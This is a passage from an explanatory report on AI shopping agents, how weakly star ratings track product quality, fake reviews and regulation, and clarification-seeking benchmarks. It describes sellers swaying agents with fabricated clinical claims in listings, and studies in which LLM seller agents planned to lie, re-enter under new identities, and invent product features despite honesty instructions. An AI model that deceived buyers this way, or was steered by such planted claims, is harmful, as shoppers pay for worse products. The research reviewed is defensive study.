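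Chu and Hou kept the products' numbers equal and added persuasive text to an invented brand's description. Sales pressure, such as claims of limited stock, worked in only about one trial in ten. A fabricated claim of clinical evidence beat the real brand 73% of the time and was worth up to 0.17 extra stars. With this claim, Gemini chose the invented brand in 99% of trials, GPT-4o-mini in 69% and Claude in 55%. More aggressive claims worked even better on GPT-4o-mini but reduced Claude's rate to 9%.

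This is manipulation of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant describe, and it costs a seller almost nothing to try. It also becomes less effective as more sellers use it, as Goodhart's law would suggest. When one invented brand used such claims, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. When all nine used them, the claims no longer set any brand apart, and the real brand's share recovered to 94%. But a brand that stopped would lose out, because brands without such claims got no recommendations once others were making them.

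### Whether shoppers lose by it

The experiments are strong evidence that agents given a vague request rely heavily on ratings, prices, reviews and badges. They are much weaker evidence of harm, because the mock shops deliver no products and none of the experiments measures the true utility of what the agent picked. ACES comes closest with its trials of identical products, where the losses were mostly small amounts of money.

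A strong response to ratings may even be an advantage. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the higher-rated of two honest products is the better one 57% of the time. The effect Cherep and colleagues measured for GPT-5 implies that it picks the higher-rated product about 81% of the time. Going by ratings alone, it would then choose the better product about 54% of the time. People in the same experiment picked the higher-rated product only about 52 or 53% of the time, so they would choose the better one just over 50% of the time. Both results are close to chance, but the agent does slightly better. How much weight an agent should give ratings depends on how closely they track product quality.

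GPT-4.1's choices in ACES imply that it would pay two thirds more for a product rated 0.1 stars higher. If that difference in rating is mostly luck, the shopper could pay $67 for a lamp hardly better than one at $40.

Most of the tests also offer the agent only two to ten products, which limits what they can reveal because such a short list puts very little optimisation pressure on a proxy. In the earlier illustration with 2% bought ratings, choosing by rating did worse than picking at random only on longer lists. An agent in real use may look through a hundred lamps, some of them from sellers who have studied what agents tend to choose. The experiments with rewritten titles and invented clinical trials show that such sellers could do well, but none of those experiments tested whether they could sell a bad product.

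## How closely ratings and reviews follow product quality

An agent that relies on star ratings serves its shopper well only if higher-rated products tend to be better. They do, but the relationship is weak. In *Navigating by the stars*, De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) compared Amazon ratings with laboratory tests and found so little agreement that they called shoppers' trust in the average rating an "illusion of validity". Other marketing researchers replied that laboratory tests were the wrong standard.

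### Stars against laboratory tests

De Langhe and colleagues compared the average Amazon ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories, including car seats, bike helmets and air filters, with their scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests competing products. The products had 344,157 Amazon ratings in total, according to The Conversation. The higher-rated of two products had the better test score only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study*. Even when the ratings differed by more than a full star, the figure was only about 65%. An agent comparing a 4.7-star lamp with a 4.5-star one has a much smaller difference to go on.

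The researchers also checked resale prices, because reliable products should hold their value. Ratings didn't predict those either. Resale prices come from people trading used goods, so it is harder to attribute the result entirely to a quirk of Consumer Reports. Resale prices are an imperfect check, because a famous brand may hold its value for reasons other than reliability.

Within a category, the correlation between ratings and test scores averaged 0.18, and in 34% of categories it was negative, so higher-rated products tended to test worse. Most of these negative correlations could be due to chance, because with only about ten products per category, roughly 30% of correlations would be negative even if the true value were 0.18 everywhere. The figures are about as consistent with a weak link in most categories as with a decent link in some and none in others.

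Köcher and Köcher (2018), in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, repeated the study in Germany, comparing ratings on Amazon's German site with scores from Stiftung Warentest, the German counterpart of Consumer Reports. Across 1,322 consumer electronics products in 224 categories, the average correlation was again 0.18. The test winner also had the best rating in 69 categories, or 31%, according to TU Dortmund University's *Should We Trust the Stars?*. Choosing the top-rated product was therefore better than picking at random, which would have found the winner at least 17% of the time, as a category had about six products on average.

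Price was a better guide to test scores than star ratings were. In the full German analysis, which appears in Köcher's doctoral dissertation, price alone accounted for 9.6% of the variation in test scores, and the average rating for less than 0.5%. This suggests that an agent is misreading the listing if it treats stars as its main evidence of quality and price only as a cost. The most expensive product still isn't always the best choice, since one that tests slightly better for twice the money may be a worse buy.

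### Whether test scores are the right standard

In *Imperfect Progress*, Simonson (2016) considered these conclusions overstated. Simonson argued that reviews collect word of mouth and often greatly improve people's ability to estimate quality, and that shoppers decide for themselves how to combine them with other sources. Only a small minority of shoppers use Consumer Reports. Simonson also doubted that its scores measure objective quality, and noted that its methods had once drawn severe criticism.

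The last doubt is the easiest to test, and the German replication tested it. A different organisation using different methods produced the same correlation, so the result doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Consumer Reports. The broader objection still stands, because a laboratory can measure a lamp's brightness and bend its arm ten thousand times, but its score may leave out how the lamp looks on a desk or whether the switch is annoying. Buyers notice these things, and they are as much a part of true utility as the hinge's durability.

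De Langhe and his co-authors replied to their critics in *Star wars* (2016) that objective performance matters and that people trust ratings as a sign of it far more than they should. This claim is narrower than saying ratings are useless, and the evidence supports it well.

Winer and Fader (2016) raised a different objection in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*. They found the low correlation unsurprising and questioned why it mattered. Shoppers use several sources, and sources that don't correlate with one another are more useful in combination. For illustration, suppose that star ratings and test scores each have a correlation of 0.4 with true utility. If their correlation with each other is 0.18, the best combination of the two has a correlation of about 0.52 with true utility. If it is 0.9, the best combination reaches only 0.41, hardly better than using one alone.

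But the example assumes that stars have a correlation of 0.4 with true utility, which nobody in this exchange measured. The correlation of 0.18 between stars and laboratory tests could mean that stars capture something valuable that laboratories miss, or that stars are mostly noise. Which is more plausible probably depends on the product. Hardly any buyer of a child's car seat learns how it performs in a crash, so laboratory tests are clearly the better guide there. A lamp is a mixed case, since buyers soon notice glare but not a hinge that fails after two years.

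Winer and Fader's argument also applies only to those who consult more than one source. The agents in the mock-shop experiments had only the listings. In principle, an agent could look up laboratory test results for every purchase, which few people bother to do. This may be one of the better arguments for using an agent.

### Why ratings drift

Very few buyers leave reviews. The Conversation cites data from one large retailer where 1.5% did. Reviewers are more often delighted or furious than content, which can shift the average rating considerably.

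Suppose 10,000 people buy a lamp, and 1,000 of them would give it five stars, 8,500 four stars and 500 one star. The average over all buyers would be 3.95. If 150 buyers leave reviews, 50 from each group, the listing shows 3.33 stars. If the 150 are instead 100 five-star buyers, 25 four-star buyers and 25 one-star buyers, it shows 4.17. A seller can therefore raise a product's rating by encouraging happy customers to post reviews, even if every review is truthful.

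Ratings also reflect things other than the product. In a survey of earlier research, Köcher mentions people who give one star for slow shipping or accidentally rate the wrong item. Reviewers tend to conform to the majority of earlier ratings, so a product that gets high ratings early by luck can keep getting them.

Ratings can also rise over time while products stay the same. ZEW Mannheim's *More High-Star Ratings in Product Reviews* describes a study in which researchers at ZEW Mannheim and Stanford compared the stars in more than five million reviews with the accompanying text. Stars had gone up, although the texts indicated no change in quality. When an agent compares an old product with a new one, a lamp that got most of its reviews when people were stricter will therefore look worse than an equally good lamp that came out last spring.

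In the German data, the link between stars and test scores was clearest for products new to the market, and Köcher and Köcher could not detect one for older products. They had expected this because early buyers tend to know more about the type of product. As less expert buyers add ratings, the average may become less informative even though it is based on more reviews.

The effect of price on ratings is less clear. Among products with the same test score, de Langhe and colleagues found higher ratings for expensive products and premium brands. ConsumerAffairs' *Star ratings may be fooling shoppers, a new study finds* describes a study with the opposite result, in which people who pay more expect more and give a product a lower rating when it disappoints them. Both findings could be right. Buyers may rate an expensive lamp higher for its nicer finish, which tests don't measure, but lower because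 they expected more from it. Researchers disagree about the direction of the effect, so it would be hard to program an agent to correct for price.

Raters' expectations alone can make a worse option score higher than a better one. Meister and Reinholtz (2022) showed this in *User-Generated Star Ratings Are Not Inherently Comparable*, using two small online jobs in place of products. Both involved counting zeros in a grid, and both usually paid 5 cents per correct answer. One job had a 10% chance of paying 25 cents instead, while the other had a 10% chance of paying 4 cents. The first job therefore never paid less than the second and sometimes paid much more. But most people who did the first job missed a large bonus, while most who did the second avoided a small loss. They gave the better job an average of 3.73 stars and the worse one 4.44.

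Meister and Reinholtz then let new participants choose a job. Among those who saw only the pay, 4.3% picked the worse job, compared with 92.3% of those who saw only the star ratings. Among those who saw both, 15.1% still picked the worse job, although the pay was enough to identify the better one.

The researchers designed the jobs to make the effect large, and most pairs of lamps won't create such clearly different expectations. But the cause is hard to remove, because people rate one product at a time and shoppers use the ratings to compare several. All the ratings were honest, and collecting more would only have produced a more precise estimate of the wrong ranking.

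### What a review count does and doesn't tell

An average rating becomes more stable as the number of reviews grows. Its typical error from chance is the standard deviation of individual reviews divided by the square root of their number. If the standard deviation is about 1.2 stars, an average of four reviews is typically off by 0.6 stars, and an average of 2,000 by less than 0.03. More reviews give a better estimate of what reviewers think, but they don't reduce the difference between reviewers and other buyers, or between what buyers notice and what a laboratory measures.

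Evidence is mixed on whether larger samples bring ratings closer to test scores. De Langhe and colleagues found that ratings agreed better with the tests when the averages were more precise, but Köcher and Köcher found no such effect. They did find that products with more reviews tended to test somewhat better, as in the American data. This is probably because good products sell more and stay on the market longer, so the number of reviews may itself be weak evidence of quality.

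The American Marketing Association's *Why Retailers Should Rethink Their Online Review Strategy* (2018) warns that shoppers who choose products by their number of reviews may end up with an older product with outdated features, or a lower-rated one that gathered its reviews through steep discounts. A brand-new product may have hardly any reviews and still be the best on the market. If agents favour products with many reviews, a better newcomer may take a long time to catch up.

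Shoppers often ignore the count when they judge an average, according to de Langhe and colleagues. An agent can take it into account with the method described earlier, which counts the average for similar products as extra reviews. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and the formula is:

adjusted rating = (m × typical rating + n × product's average) / (m + n)

Here n is the number of reviews the product has, and m is how many reviews the typical rating should count for. Suppose that similar lamps average 4.3 stars and that this counts for 20 reviews. A lamp with 5.0 stars from four reviews gets

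(20 × 4.3 + 4 × 5.0) / 24 = 4.42

and a lamp with 4.6 stars from 2,000 reviews gets

(20 × 4.3 + 2,000 × 4.6) / 2,020 = 4.60

The second lamp now ranks higher, because its 2,000 reviews have almost completely outweighed the typical rating.

The value of m should equal the variance of individual reviews divided by the variance of true average ratings across products. Köcher collected the ratings of 85 best-selling electric kettles on Amazon's German site, and their averages had a standard deviation of 0.31. If individual reviews have a standard deviation of 1.2, then m is 1.2² / 0.31², or about 15. The right value is probably a bit higher, since part of the spread between the kettles was due to chance. In a category where true average ratings differ a lot, m would be smaller, because a few reviews would then be more informative.

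Shrinkage takes little computation, and an agent that picks the highest average without it will too often choose new products whose first few reviews happened to be good. But the formula gives every review the same weight, even if it is outdated or fake. If the maker of the second lamp switches to a cheaper hinge and the next 100 reviews average 3.0 stars, the adjusted rating drops only from 4.60 to 4.52. It would drop faster if the agent gave recent reviews more weight. The formula also counts reviews the seller bought the same as genuine ones, and the first lamp needs only 11 more five-star reviews to overtake the second.

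### Fake reviews and the law

Some sellers buy reviews. In their 2022 paper *The Market for Fake Reviews*, Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers through private Facebook groups. Ratings and sales rose while the recruiting lasted. Once it stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many of these products were poor. The earlier illustration, in which an agent did worse by comparing more lamps, assumed that products with bought ratings were bad, and this study gives that assumption some support. It doesn't show whether the assumed rate of one listing in fifty is realistic. The Conversation cites an estimate that about 16% of restaurant reviews on Yelp were suspicious or fake, but that figure covers restaurants and counts reviews rather than products.

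A US Federal Trade Commission rule on reviews took effect on October 21, 2024. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists six prohibited practices: fake reviews, payment for reviews that express a particular opinion, undisclosed reviews by insiders, company-run sites that pose as independent, suppression of reviews, and fake signs of influence such as bought followers. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026). If each fake review is a separate violation, 200 of them could cost a seller more than $10 million.

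By December 2025 the FTC had alleged a breach of the rule in only one case, against a company called Growth Cave (DLA Piper, 2025). That case was mainly about false earnings claims. On December 22 the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, giving them five business days to confirm a plan to comply.

In April 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly helped children grow taller. The FTC alleged that the company had offered customers incentives for five-star reviews and had employees post fake ones. In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, accusing it of advertising repair firms that didn't exist and posting five-star reviews for them. Both cases are flagrant, and neither involves a product like a desk lamp.

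The rule also leaves room for sellers to distort reviews legally. KJK points out that a seller may offer a discount for a review as long as it doesn't require a positive one. Buyers who get a discount may be generous anyway. The rule's six prohibitions also don't obviously cover the trick, mentioned earlier, of listing one lamp under ten names and keeping the listing that happens to get the best ratings.

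The United Kingdom banned fake reviews in April 2025, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. Its ban puts more responsibility on the shops, because anyone who publishes reviews must take reasonable steps to keep fake ones out. That seems sensible, since a large shop can see accounts and purchase records that agents and regulators usually can't. The Competition and Markets Authority's 2026 fines and settlements covered consumer law as a whole, so it is hard to tell from the totals how actively it has pursued fake reviews.

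### When the sellers are AI agents too

Sellers can also use AI agents, which may discover weaknesses in a reputation system without being told about them. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (May 2026), using a simulated market where OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. Each seller chose whether to make a high-quality or low-quality product and which quality to advertise. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, then gave a thumbs up or down.

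Sellers in this market earned the most by lying. A seller made $4 on a high-quality product described honestly, $1 on a low-quality product described honestly, and $6 on a low-quality product sold as high-quality. That last sale left the buyer $4 worse off. Lying could hurt a seller only by damaging its reputation.

Before each decision, the researchers asked the sellers about their plans. All of them planned to exploit the end of the market, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. About 63% planned to return under a new identity, and 43% planned to take advantage of the early rounds, before any ratings appeared. Human sellers also behave worse when about to leave. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers quit.

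In each run of the market, an average of 46 out of 357 completed sales, or about 13%, involved misrepresentation. Most sales were honest even though lying was more profitable, perhaps because the sellers took their ratings into account.

The researchers then let sellers who advertised high quality back the claim with an $8 deposit. A buyer who felt cheated could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit if it was false. A challenged lie lost the seller $2 instead of earning $6. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, a lie backed by a deposit earns 6 − 8p on average, so honesty earns more once p exceeds one quarter. Misrepresented sales fell to 14 out of about 462, or 3%, and both buyers and sellers were better off.

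These numbers come from five runs with one fairly old model, and they are not very stable. In further runs, where sellers could message each other and received news of financial pressure such as higher fees, misrepresented sales fell below ten per run even without deposits. During a price war, deposits made little difference. The simulation also revealed a product's quality straight after the sale. It is unclear how a deposit would work for a lamp, because the seller could collect it long before a weak hinge gave way.

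### Cleaning up the evidence

Deposits change sellers' incentives, but a shopping agent can also change how it reads reviews, without anyone's cooperation. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) developed a method for doing this in *ANTIDOTE*. They collected 131,459 reviews of 2,085 products from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao, and found in a sample that only about 20% of the text concerned any specific feature of the product. Much of the rest was general praise and emotion. When they added more empty praise to the reviews of the product an AI model had ranked last, the product rose in the ranking, although the praise contained no new information about it.

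Their remedy first extracts every concrete claim from the reviews, such as "the battery lasts all day", and discards the rest. It then merges claims that mean the same thing, but keeps praise and criticism of the same feature separate. The agent sees whether anyone made a claim but not how many people did, so repeating a claim has no effect.

Merging worked well against repetition. In the hardest test, the researchers inserted invented claims about features into every review of the last-ranked product. With GPT-5.5, the product rose by 40 places without a defence and by 14 with merging. When only a fifth of the reviews contained invented claims, it rose by 13 places without the defence and 10 with it. Merging hardly helped there, as expected, because it doesn't check whether a claim is true, so a false claim needs to appear only once to get through. The full system did much better against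 empty praise, limiting the rise to two places.

Merging has a drawback that the researchers' main measure wouldn't detect, which is that thirty complaints about a lamp's sagging arm end up looking the same as one complaint from an unlucky buyer. It also conflicts with shrinkage, which relies on the number of reviews, because merging discards the number of people who agree. Hou and colleagues report better recommendations even when nobody was attacking the reviews, but another AI model judged these by their relevance to the shopper, not by how the products performed. Where fake reviews are rare, an agent would probably do better to keep the counts.

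A marketplace can also penalise sellers who attract complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (July 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues designed such a penalty for markets where AI agents write the listings. These agents often invented product features to compete with rivals, even when instructed to be honest. The marketplace in the simulation can't check the claims. It sees only how often customers complain, and some complaints are mistaken.

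The penalty a seller loses from its reputation in each round is

penalty = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − τ)

and nothing at all if the complaint rate is below τ. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied customers complained by mistake and τ was 7.5%, so an honest seller had some margin. The constant c sets the overall severity. With λ at 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess of complaints as one with no reputation left. The reason for being harsher on trusted sellers is that customers check their claims less carefully, so each complaint stands for more undetected lies.

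Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty and 96% under an older method called Beta reputation. Beta reputation is closely related to the shrinkage formula, and one weakness is that a long good record dilutes recent complaints, as with the lamp with the cheaper hinge described above.

The penalty protected buyers mainly by moving sales away from dishonest sellers, and by itself it barely made those sellers more honest. They cut back on inventing features only when the researchers also gave them a short note after each fall in reputation, suggesting that they reconsider what might have caused it. With the note and a memory of past penalties, the rate of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in two openly available models, and by 17 and 34 points in two commercial ones. A marketplace can't normally add such a note to a seller's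 own software.

This protection also depends on informative complaints. Yang and colleagues found that it collapsed when misled customers complained barely more often than satisfied ones. That could easily happen with claims that buyers can't check, such as how long a hinge will last. Laboratory tests are more useful than reviews for these claims.

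## Whether a clearer request improves the choice

An agent asked only for a "good" product has to rely on stars, badges and prices. If vague requests cause most poor choices, shoppers could prevent many of them by saying more, and agents could prevent others by asking questions. The evidence from ACES was mixed. Adding one sentence about price changed what the agents bought, but telling them to ignore a product's position mostly failed. Extra detail can also improve the list of products an agent compares, because the agent can add the new terms to its search. But the detail helps only if the agent then looks up the facts needed to apply it.

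### Coffee by the gram

Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested whether a clearer request improves the choice, using Tool-Lab, a simulated shop where an agent has to request each fact about a product separately. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment in which eight AI models chose between coffee products. The goal either specified the lowest price per weight or was vaguer. Inspecting a fact was either free or cost a simulated $10.

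The table shows how often the agents chose the coffee with the lowest unit price, averaged across the models.

| | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |
| Specific goal | 94% | 83% |

The specific goal added only 5 percentage points when inspection was free, but 54 when it cost $10.

When the goal was vague and there was a fee, the agents often did not request the package weight. Suppose one bag of coffee costs $9 and another costs $14. An agent that has only the prices will probably take the $9 bag. But if the $9 bag holds 250 grams and the $14 bag holds 500, the $9 bag costs more per gram (3.6 cents instead of 2.8). Any of these models could do the division if it had the weights. A goal that mentions price per weight makes it clear which facts the agent needs.

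The agents also often skipped the cents, which Tool-Lab listed separately from the dollars. No real shop does that, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in one field. Even then, the models could leave out the weight.

The agents that didn't look up unit prices may not have been wrong. If the $10 were the shopper's own money, no saving on a bag of coffee would cover the cost of even one inspection, so the agents that paid to find the lowest unit price may have served the shopper worse. A shopper who makes a vague request may also prefer better coffee to cheaper coffee. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about which facts agents look up than about how well they shop.

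The burden on real agents is smaller, mainly time and computing, and the operator usually pays for the computing. Wadi and Ma found that an item's position on the page affected the final choice mainly when models used little reasoning effort, which is also the cheaper setting. An operator that saves money on computing might therefore get an agent that checks less and relies more on list order.

### Needs that shoppers leave out

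Few people write requests as exact as "lowest price per gram". Cherep and colleagues point out that someone who had to specify every detail might as well do the job themselves. Shahidi and colleagues are hopeful that agents will make it easier to find out what people want, which would let shoppers keep their requests short.

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tests how well agents piece together what a shopper wants. The researchers, who work at the shopping platform Shopee, created 662 tasks from real Amazon products and reviews. A typical task has ten requirements. Six are in the shopper's request, two are in a profile the agent can look up, and the shopper reveals the last two only if the agent asks about them. The agent can take up to 100 steps, such as searching or opening a product page, and ask up to ten questions before it must recommend one product. The recommendation counts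 as correct if it is the product the researchers had in mind or meets every requirement.

In one task, the shopper wants a wireless charger with an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", which the agent has to recognise as micro USB. The shopper's profile lists a preference for black. If the agent asks a question that mentions ratings or reviews, it learns that the charger should average at least 3.5 stars. If it asks about cables or ports, it learns that the charger should use USB.

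The table shows results for five of the seven models Du and colleagues tested, including the share of requirements from each source that the recommended product met.

| Model | Correct answers | Met, from request | Met, from profile | Met, from answers | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 3.8 |
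| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.5% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 2.0 |

All the models did better on requirements stated in the request than on those that only a question would reveal. But Claude Opus 4.6, which asked the fewest questions, was the most accurate. It rarely asked anything, yet it met 69% of the unstated requirements, while GPT-5.4 asked nearly four questions per task and met 71%. Opus failed to finish 15% of its tasks. When it did recommend a product, it was right about 67% of the time.

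This seems to count against the idea that agents should ask more, but the benchmark probably understates the value of asking because many of the hidden requirements seem easy to meet by accident. Most wireless chargers use USB, for example, and plenty have at least 3.5 stars. An agent that didn't ask would be less likely to meet a shopper's unstated need for a lamp that clamps onto a glass desk.

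Nearly all the models in EComAgentBench read the profile, but they still missed between 27% and 57% of its requirements. In Cherep and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, agents treated a one-line profile almost as a rule. Those agents had one preference and two products to consider, while an agent in EComAgentBench has to track ten requirements through dozens of steps. A shopper therefore can't rely on an agent to apply a saved preference during a long search.

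The best evidence that clearer requests help comes from differences in how the shoppers worded them. The seven models averaged 27.2% accuracy when a request only hinted at three or more requirements, and 51.8% when it hinted at one or none. Adding requirements in plain words didn't lower accuracy. The tasks may have differed in other ways too, and few real shoppers describe a plug by its shape. Still, *ShoppingComp* (2025), which compares AI models with human experts, also identifies trouble inferring unstated requirements as a dominant cause of failure.

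Plain wording doesn't help as much when the answer is in the reviews. Requirements about reviewers' experiences, such as whether a charger's angle is adjustable, had the lowest success rates of any type, from 34% to 67% depending on the model. Usually the agent hadn't found the evidence. Du and colleagues checked 104 failures in which the agent had retrieved some reviews of the product it recommended, and those reviews contained the relevant information in only 28 cases. A request for a lamp whose arm still holds its position after two years is clear, but an agent could easily fail it for the same reason.

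### Deciding when to ask

An agent may be unsure because forty lamps look equally suitable, or because the request doesn't say enough. Asking the shopper a question mainly helps with the second problem. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent report two separate numbers at each step, its confidence in its next action and an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much the request leaves out. If that estimate reaches a set threshold, the agent has to ask.

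Matsnev tested this with five models on a set of shopping tasks, half of which omitted important details. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's questions that were warranted with the share of incomplete requests that it identified. The two-number method scored higher than two methods with a single confidence number with all five models. On a similar set of household tasks, its average score was 73% higher than one of those methods' and 36% higher than the other's.

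For comparison, an agent that always asked a question would get an F1 score of 0.67 on such a test, because half of its questions would be warranted and it would miss no incomplete requests. Real shoppers nearly always leave something out, so recognising an incomplete request is easier than working out which missing details are worth the shopper's time.

Agents are still bad at finding out what a shopper's request leaves out. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models requests such as "Find me milks & creams". A simulated shopper held back an average of 7.1 requirements, such as package size, dietary needs and maximum price, which the agents could ask about. Agents with no limit on questions learned only 31.1% of these requirements, or about two.

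Zhang and colleagues also measured what questions cost the person who has to answer them:

attention cost of a question = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

Another AI model rates each question's reading effort and avoidability from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if the agent could find the answer itself or doesn't need it. A clear question about the height of the shopper's monitor might get an overall score of 1.2, while a muddled one about a price already on the page might get 2.5. When two human annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they judged the higher-scoring one more tiring in 75% of the cases where they saw a difference.

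Across the shopping task and three kinds of customer service, allowing only one question kept 49% of the benefit of asking and took 27% as much attention. Allowing three kept 80% of the benefit and took 64% as much attention. Some models ask much better questions than others. In telephone and internet support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points out of 100, while the much newer GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Older experiments may therefore underestimate how much good questions can help.

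The researchers also had the agent check each question against a record of what the user had already said before asking it. This saved the user's attention overall, but on the shopping task it sometimes blocked useful questions because the agent mistook options on a product page for the shopper's stated preferences. For example, an agent might see that a lamp comes in black and assume the shopper wants black. Requiring a proper reason for each blocked question raised the score by 5.2 points on the three models tested.

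All these results depend on how much information the simulated shopper volunteers. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, the review step raised the score by 11.7 points when users revealed only what the agent asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the benchmarks' original instructions. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody knows which behaviour is more realistic. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), simulated customers withhold each hint about size, colour, fit or budget 10% of the time at the easiest level and always at the hardest.

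Sometimes the agent can search for the missing detail in old orders or emails instead. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this choice for several agents that share one person's attention. Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

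q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the shopper's records contain the size of the desk, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if they do. The first search then succeeds 30% of the time. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. At some point, asking the shopper becomes better than searching again. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer.

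In the model, agents also can't decide well in isolation, because each question delays the others in the queue. In simulations, a rule that accounts for these delays cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. This matters mainly to someone who has several agents working at once, such as one booking a trip, one comparing laptops and one planning a party.

### Paying for verified facts

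An agent can't learn how strong a lamp's hinge is by asking the shopper, and it probably can't learn this from the listing either. In *Paying to Know*, Ventirozos and Shardlow (2026) propose a market in which agents pay small sums for verified product information. Sellers would offer some facts free and charge for others, and independent laboratories and reviewers could also sell evidence. Reviewers whose claims turned out to be false would lose reputation and future income.

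The proposal's main example is an agent looking for a reliable used car for under £9,000. It pays £0.25 for a summary of the service history and £1.50 for a fuller version with diagnostic codes. It also pays small fees to check whether the car has been stolen or has unpaid finance. It puts about £20 towards an independent inspection only if the car still looks promising. For a replacement engine belt costing £15 to £35, it would spend only a fraction of a penny to check that the belt fits, £0.03 for the supplier's record and £0.05 for a certificate of the belt's materials and origin. These prices are illustrative, and the proposal is a position paper with no measurements.

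The agent has to decide what a fact is worth before seeing it, and for that it needs a realistic idea of how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose lamp A would leave a shopper $30 ahead if its hinge is sound and $20 behind if it isn't, while lamp B would certainly leave them $12 ahead. An agent that thinks A's hinge is probably sound will buy A. A test result that exposes a weak hinge would make it switch to B, a gain of $32. If p is the probability that the hinge is sound, the test is worth

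value of the test = (1 − p) × $32

This holds as long as p is above 0.64, since otherwise the agent would buy B without a test. If p is 0.7, the test is worth $9.60, but an overconfident agent that puts p at 0.95 would value it at $1.60 and refuse to pay $2. If p is actually 0.99, the test is worth $0.32, and an underconfident agent that puts p at 0.7 would overpay for it.

Ventirozos and Shardlow call this calibration the hard part. They want agents to pay only for facts they can't already work out, which is harder because each fact has a different price. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) addresses the general problem of when an agent should stop checking and act. It proposes giving the agent explicit information about its chance of success and the cost of each action, so that it can weigh one against the other.

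Even a well-calibrated agent can buy only the tests that sellers choose to offer. The maker of a lamp with a weak hinge could decline to sell a test result, and Ventirozos and Shardlow list such selective disclosure among the ways to skew the market. Agents could treat a missing result as a bad sign, but only once most good lamps had test results. Tool-Lab suggests that agents might also skip checks that are available, since those with vague goals checked much less when checking cost money. A charge of a few pence would presumably put them off less than the $10 charge did.

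### Criteria the shopper can't state, or states too well

The benchmarks give the simulated shopper a complete list of requirements before the conversation starts, and Wang and colleagues assume that a person's answers are always correct. Real shoppers often discover what they care about by using the product. Someone who has never worked under a badly placed lamp won't mention glare, and may not have a useful answer if the agent asks about beam angles. But they could easily say whether the lamp will stand next to a monitor. Questions about how someone will use a product may be more useful than questions about its specifications.

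Ventirozos and Shardlow note that most shopping benchmarks treat preferences as given instead of as something to discover. They cite a theoretical model in which several rounds of questions reduced mismatches far more than a longer list of final recommendations did. But they warn that an agent that asks twenty questions before every purchase would be worse than an ordinary online shop.

A shopper who states a precise criterion may get a product that meets it but is still a poor choice. Suppose someone asks for the coffee with the lowest price per gram, and the agent picks a 2-kilogram bag for $40. That is 2 cents a gram, compared with 2.8 cents for a 500-gram bag. If the household drinks only 500 grams before the coffee goes stale, it has paid 8 cents for each gram it used. The agent did what the shopper asked, but here the shopper chose price per gram as a proxy for good value.

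Asking questions can have the same result. In the charger task, the agent that asks about reviews learns that the shopper wants at least 3.5 stars. It would probably have used star ratings anyway, but the rating is now a requirement, even though the shopper presumably wants it only as a sign that the charger works. Each criterion a shopper adds may also lead the agent to neglect others the shopper took for granted.

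A shopper can avoid some of this by stating firm limits and a purpose, such as "under $50, for typing at night beside a monitor, with an arm that stays where I put it". The price limit is easy to check, and the purpose gives the agent a reason to consider glare without being told to. The agent would still have to find evidence about the arm, probably in the reviews, where the agents in EComAgentBench did worst.

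## Recommenders trained on clicks and viewing time

A shopping agent usually chooses from a list that a store has already ranked, however clearly the shopper describes the lamp they want. Stores, video sites and social networks typically rank items with a recommender, a system that learns from users' behaviour what to show them next. Recommenders are much older than shopping agents, and companies have tested them on millions of people, so they offer the best record of what happens when a company trains a system on a substitute for what people want. Most of the evidence below comes from social media and video, and it applies only partly to shopping, where a bad choice wastes money rather than a minute of viewing.

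### How behaviour becomes a score

A conventional recommender predicts how likely a user is to take various actions on each item, multiplies each prediction by a weight, and ranks the items by the total. A store's version might be

score = a × P(click) + b × expected seconds of viewing + c × P(purchase)

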